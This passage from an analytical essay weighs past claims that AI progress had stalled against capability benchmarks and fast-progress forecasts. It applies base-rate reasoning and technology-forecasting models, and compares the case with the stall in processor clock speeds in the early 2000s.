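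On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 scaling research that Marcus had criticised. He notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, so the curve can't show whether AI as a whole is slowing down.

It is too early to judge whether the AI100 report was right, though its panel wrote that the report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

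### The declarations compared

| Date | Who | Claim | ECI record then | ECI record a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Marcus | Possible limits of deep learning | 118.6 | 125.8 |
| October 2023 | Gates | Possible plateau in GPT technology | 125.8 | 136.4 |
| November 2024 | The Information, Reuters, Bloomberg | Weaker returns from scaling | 136.4 | 153.4 |
| November 2024 | Marcus | A stall ("stuck") | 136.4 | 153.4 |
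| August 2025 | Journalists, after GPT-5 | A slowdown, or in a few cases a stall | 150.0 | 153.4 after three months |
| November 2026 | AI100 panel | Limits of scaling, no stall | Not yet scored | Not yet scored |

The count in the first row starts on 15 March 2022, the date of Epoch AI's first record. The scores come from editions of the index that differ by about half a point.

Narrower claims of a stall were more accurate. Claims that AI as a whole had stopped improving turned out to be wrong within a year, while claims that larger pretraining runs were producing smaller gains were correct for 2024 and 2025. The mistaken claims usually assumed that AI could not keep improving once its main method reached a limit.

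### Forecasts of fast progress

Schrittwieser made forecasts specific enough to check. In September 2025 he extended METR's trend and predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026.

On METR's standard measure, a 50% chance of success, the forecast came true early. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, or just over seven without the tasks METR had made public, and Mythos then reached at least 16. The forecast failed at 80% reliability, where Mythos's horizon was only four hours by Naam's figures, or half a working day. The difference would matter to a manager deciding whether to leave an AI unsupervised all day.

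Performance on real work falls further short of the forecast. Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the estimates by ten still leaves them three or four times too long.

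Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. He relied on an OpenAI test that covers 44 occupations. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that graders had rated GPT-5.2's work on this test as good as or better than a professional's in about 71% of comparisons. By that measure, his prediction came true a year early. But the test consists of separate, clearly described assignments, and OpenAI both created the test and sells the model.

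*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, was bolder. In it, AI automates its own development during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. In early 2026, the team found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. Naam adds that the scenario had AI completing tasks of several months by late 2026, whereas a recent estimate for the best models on the same kind of task is 30 to 40 hours.

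*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but a forecast of no progress would have been much further off. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was a clearer failure. He was right that AI would become good at reading scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Narayanan and colleagues write that people in the self-driving car industry were also too optimistic for most of a decade.

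### Steady progress without acceleration

Sceptics in 2026 have mostly stopped claiming that AI has stalled and now argue about whether it will speed up. Many people at AI companies expect each generation of AI to help build the next one faster, until progress becomes explosive. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam argues that this feedback is far too weak. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

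A simplified calculation shows what that means. Suppose that each unit of progress helps AI researchers make another f units, which in turn bring f² more, and so on. The total is:

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

The feedback sustains itself only if f is at least 1. If the feedback is five to ten times too weak for that, f is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the total is 1.11 to 1.25 units. AI's help then adds 11% to 25% to progress, and each round adds less than the one before.

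Naam's two main reasons are that companies have to spend exponentially more to keep the same pace, and that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He still expects AI to improve very fast compared with almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

When he wrote this, the ECI record supported him, as it had risen in nearly a straight line since 2024. METR's time horizons fit less well, because they were doubling faster than before 2024. The evidence since then is mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining scores accelerated sharply.

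Neither result settles the question. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the points also fit quite well with a single jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one. Naam replied in November that much of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its rivals. He also cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration, though they did not determine how much AI contributed. If so, "steady" may no longer describe 2026, but Naam's argument about weak feedback could still be right.

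### What a base rate can support

Four of the declarations in the table have a score for a full year afterwards, and in every case the record score had risen by then. Four cases are too few to show that people who declare a stall are always wrong. If half of all such declarations were correct, four in a row would still fail about 6% of the time. The two from November 2024 share the same following year, so they count as one case, and three in a row would fail 12.5% of the time. Only one of the four was an unhedged claim of a stall.

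People also remember these declarations because they were prominent, and a famous failed prediction makes a better story than an obscure correct one. Some older predictions were right. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, with no useful system in sight. Good machine translation did take decades, partly because the government cut research funding after the report.

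A real stall could also follow repeated mistaken declarations of one. If progress stops in 2030, the first declaration made after that will be right even though every earlier one was wrong.

Counting years instead of declarations avoids some of these problems. A common rule for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one success and one failure to the observed record:

chance next time = (times it has happened + 1) / (number of trials + 2)

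The answer depends on what counts as a trial and as a stall:

| Record used | Calculation | Chance of a stall next year |
|---|---|---|
| Five years since 2022, none with a stall | 1/7 | 14% |
| Five years since 2022, counting 2023–24 as a stall | 2/7 | 29% |
| Fourteen years since deep learning's first big success in 2012, none with a stall | 1/16 | 6% |

These figures are starting points at best. They give good reason to reject both 90% and 0.1%, but no basis for choosing between 6% and 29%.

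J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond looked at technology more broadly in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), which covers the costs of 53 technologies, from computer memory to solar panels and chemicals. They modeled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. They then used only the earlier data to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the real costs. The errors were about as large as the model predicted.

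In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead, from a trend measured over m years, is:

error = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second comes from not knowing the true average yearly gain. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year with shocks of 5 points, and the record covers four years. A forecast for next year would typically be off by 5.6 points, and a forecast for four years ahead by 14 points, compared with an expected gain of 60. Even a simple extension of the trend would therefore be useful for several years.

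In this model, the progress lost in a bad year is not made up later, but the best forecast is that progress will resume at its usual rate. That supports patience after a disappointing stretch.

The study is weaker evidence about whether a trend will end. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved significantly, so they left out those that never took off. Their model also assumes that the average rate of improvement never changes, so it cannot be used to estimate the probability of a change. Finally, they studied costs, whereas people who say AI has stalled usually mean its abilities.

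### When processor clock speeds stopped rising

Some trends do stop, and processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, is a well-documented example. The fastest version of Intel's Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.5 billion cycles a second, in November 2000 and at 3.06 GHz two years later. Another doubling would have brought it to about 6 GHz by November 2004, but it reached only 3.8 GHz. Two decades later, Intel's fastest desktop chips ran at just over 6 GHz in short bursts. At that rate of growth, clock speed takes more than 25 years to double, compared with about two years before.

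Heat was the cause. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed:

power ∝ C × V² × f

For decades, engineers reduced the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller, which let them raise the clock speed without making the chip hotter. By the early 2000s they could hardly reduce the voltage any further, because transistors that switch at lower voltages leak much more current when they are off. The table shows what happens when engineers shrink transistors to 70% of their width and raise the clock speed by 40%.

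| | Voltage falls by 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Transistors per square centimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per square centimetre | × 1 | × 2 |

With a constant voltage, every new generation would have produced twice as much heat in the same area.

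Every maker of these chips faced the same physical limits. In June 2003, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, promised a computer with a 3 GHz IBM processor within a year, but a year later Apple's fastest computer ran at 2.5 GHz. Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004. In 2005, both Intel and its rival AMD began selling desktop processors with two cores, which do more work at once instead of running faster.

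People could recognise the stall in clock speeds sooner than one in AI. Clock speed can be measured almost exactly, and by November 2003 the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 GHz, when the trend implied 4.3 GHz. Engineers also knew the cause in advance. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that if the trends continued, chips would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005. Even so, the stall took about two years to become widely known. In *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2005), Herb Sutter told programmers to stop counting on faster clocks and dated the change to early 2003.

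Computing kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising, but other methods only partly made up for the loss. John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate in the textbook *Computer Architecture* that the performance of a single processor core grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011, 12% a year until 2015, and only about 3.5% a year after that. Programs that could divide their work among many cores, including those that train AI, improved much more.

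The reports of November 2024 described several companies having the same trouble at once, and a shortage of data was a plausible shared cause. As with clock speeds in 2004, this shared trouble was good evidence of a limit on one method, but it didn't show how well the alternatives would work. Extra cores did little for many ordinary programs, while reasoning models kept the ECI record rising as fast as before.
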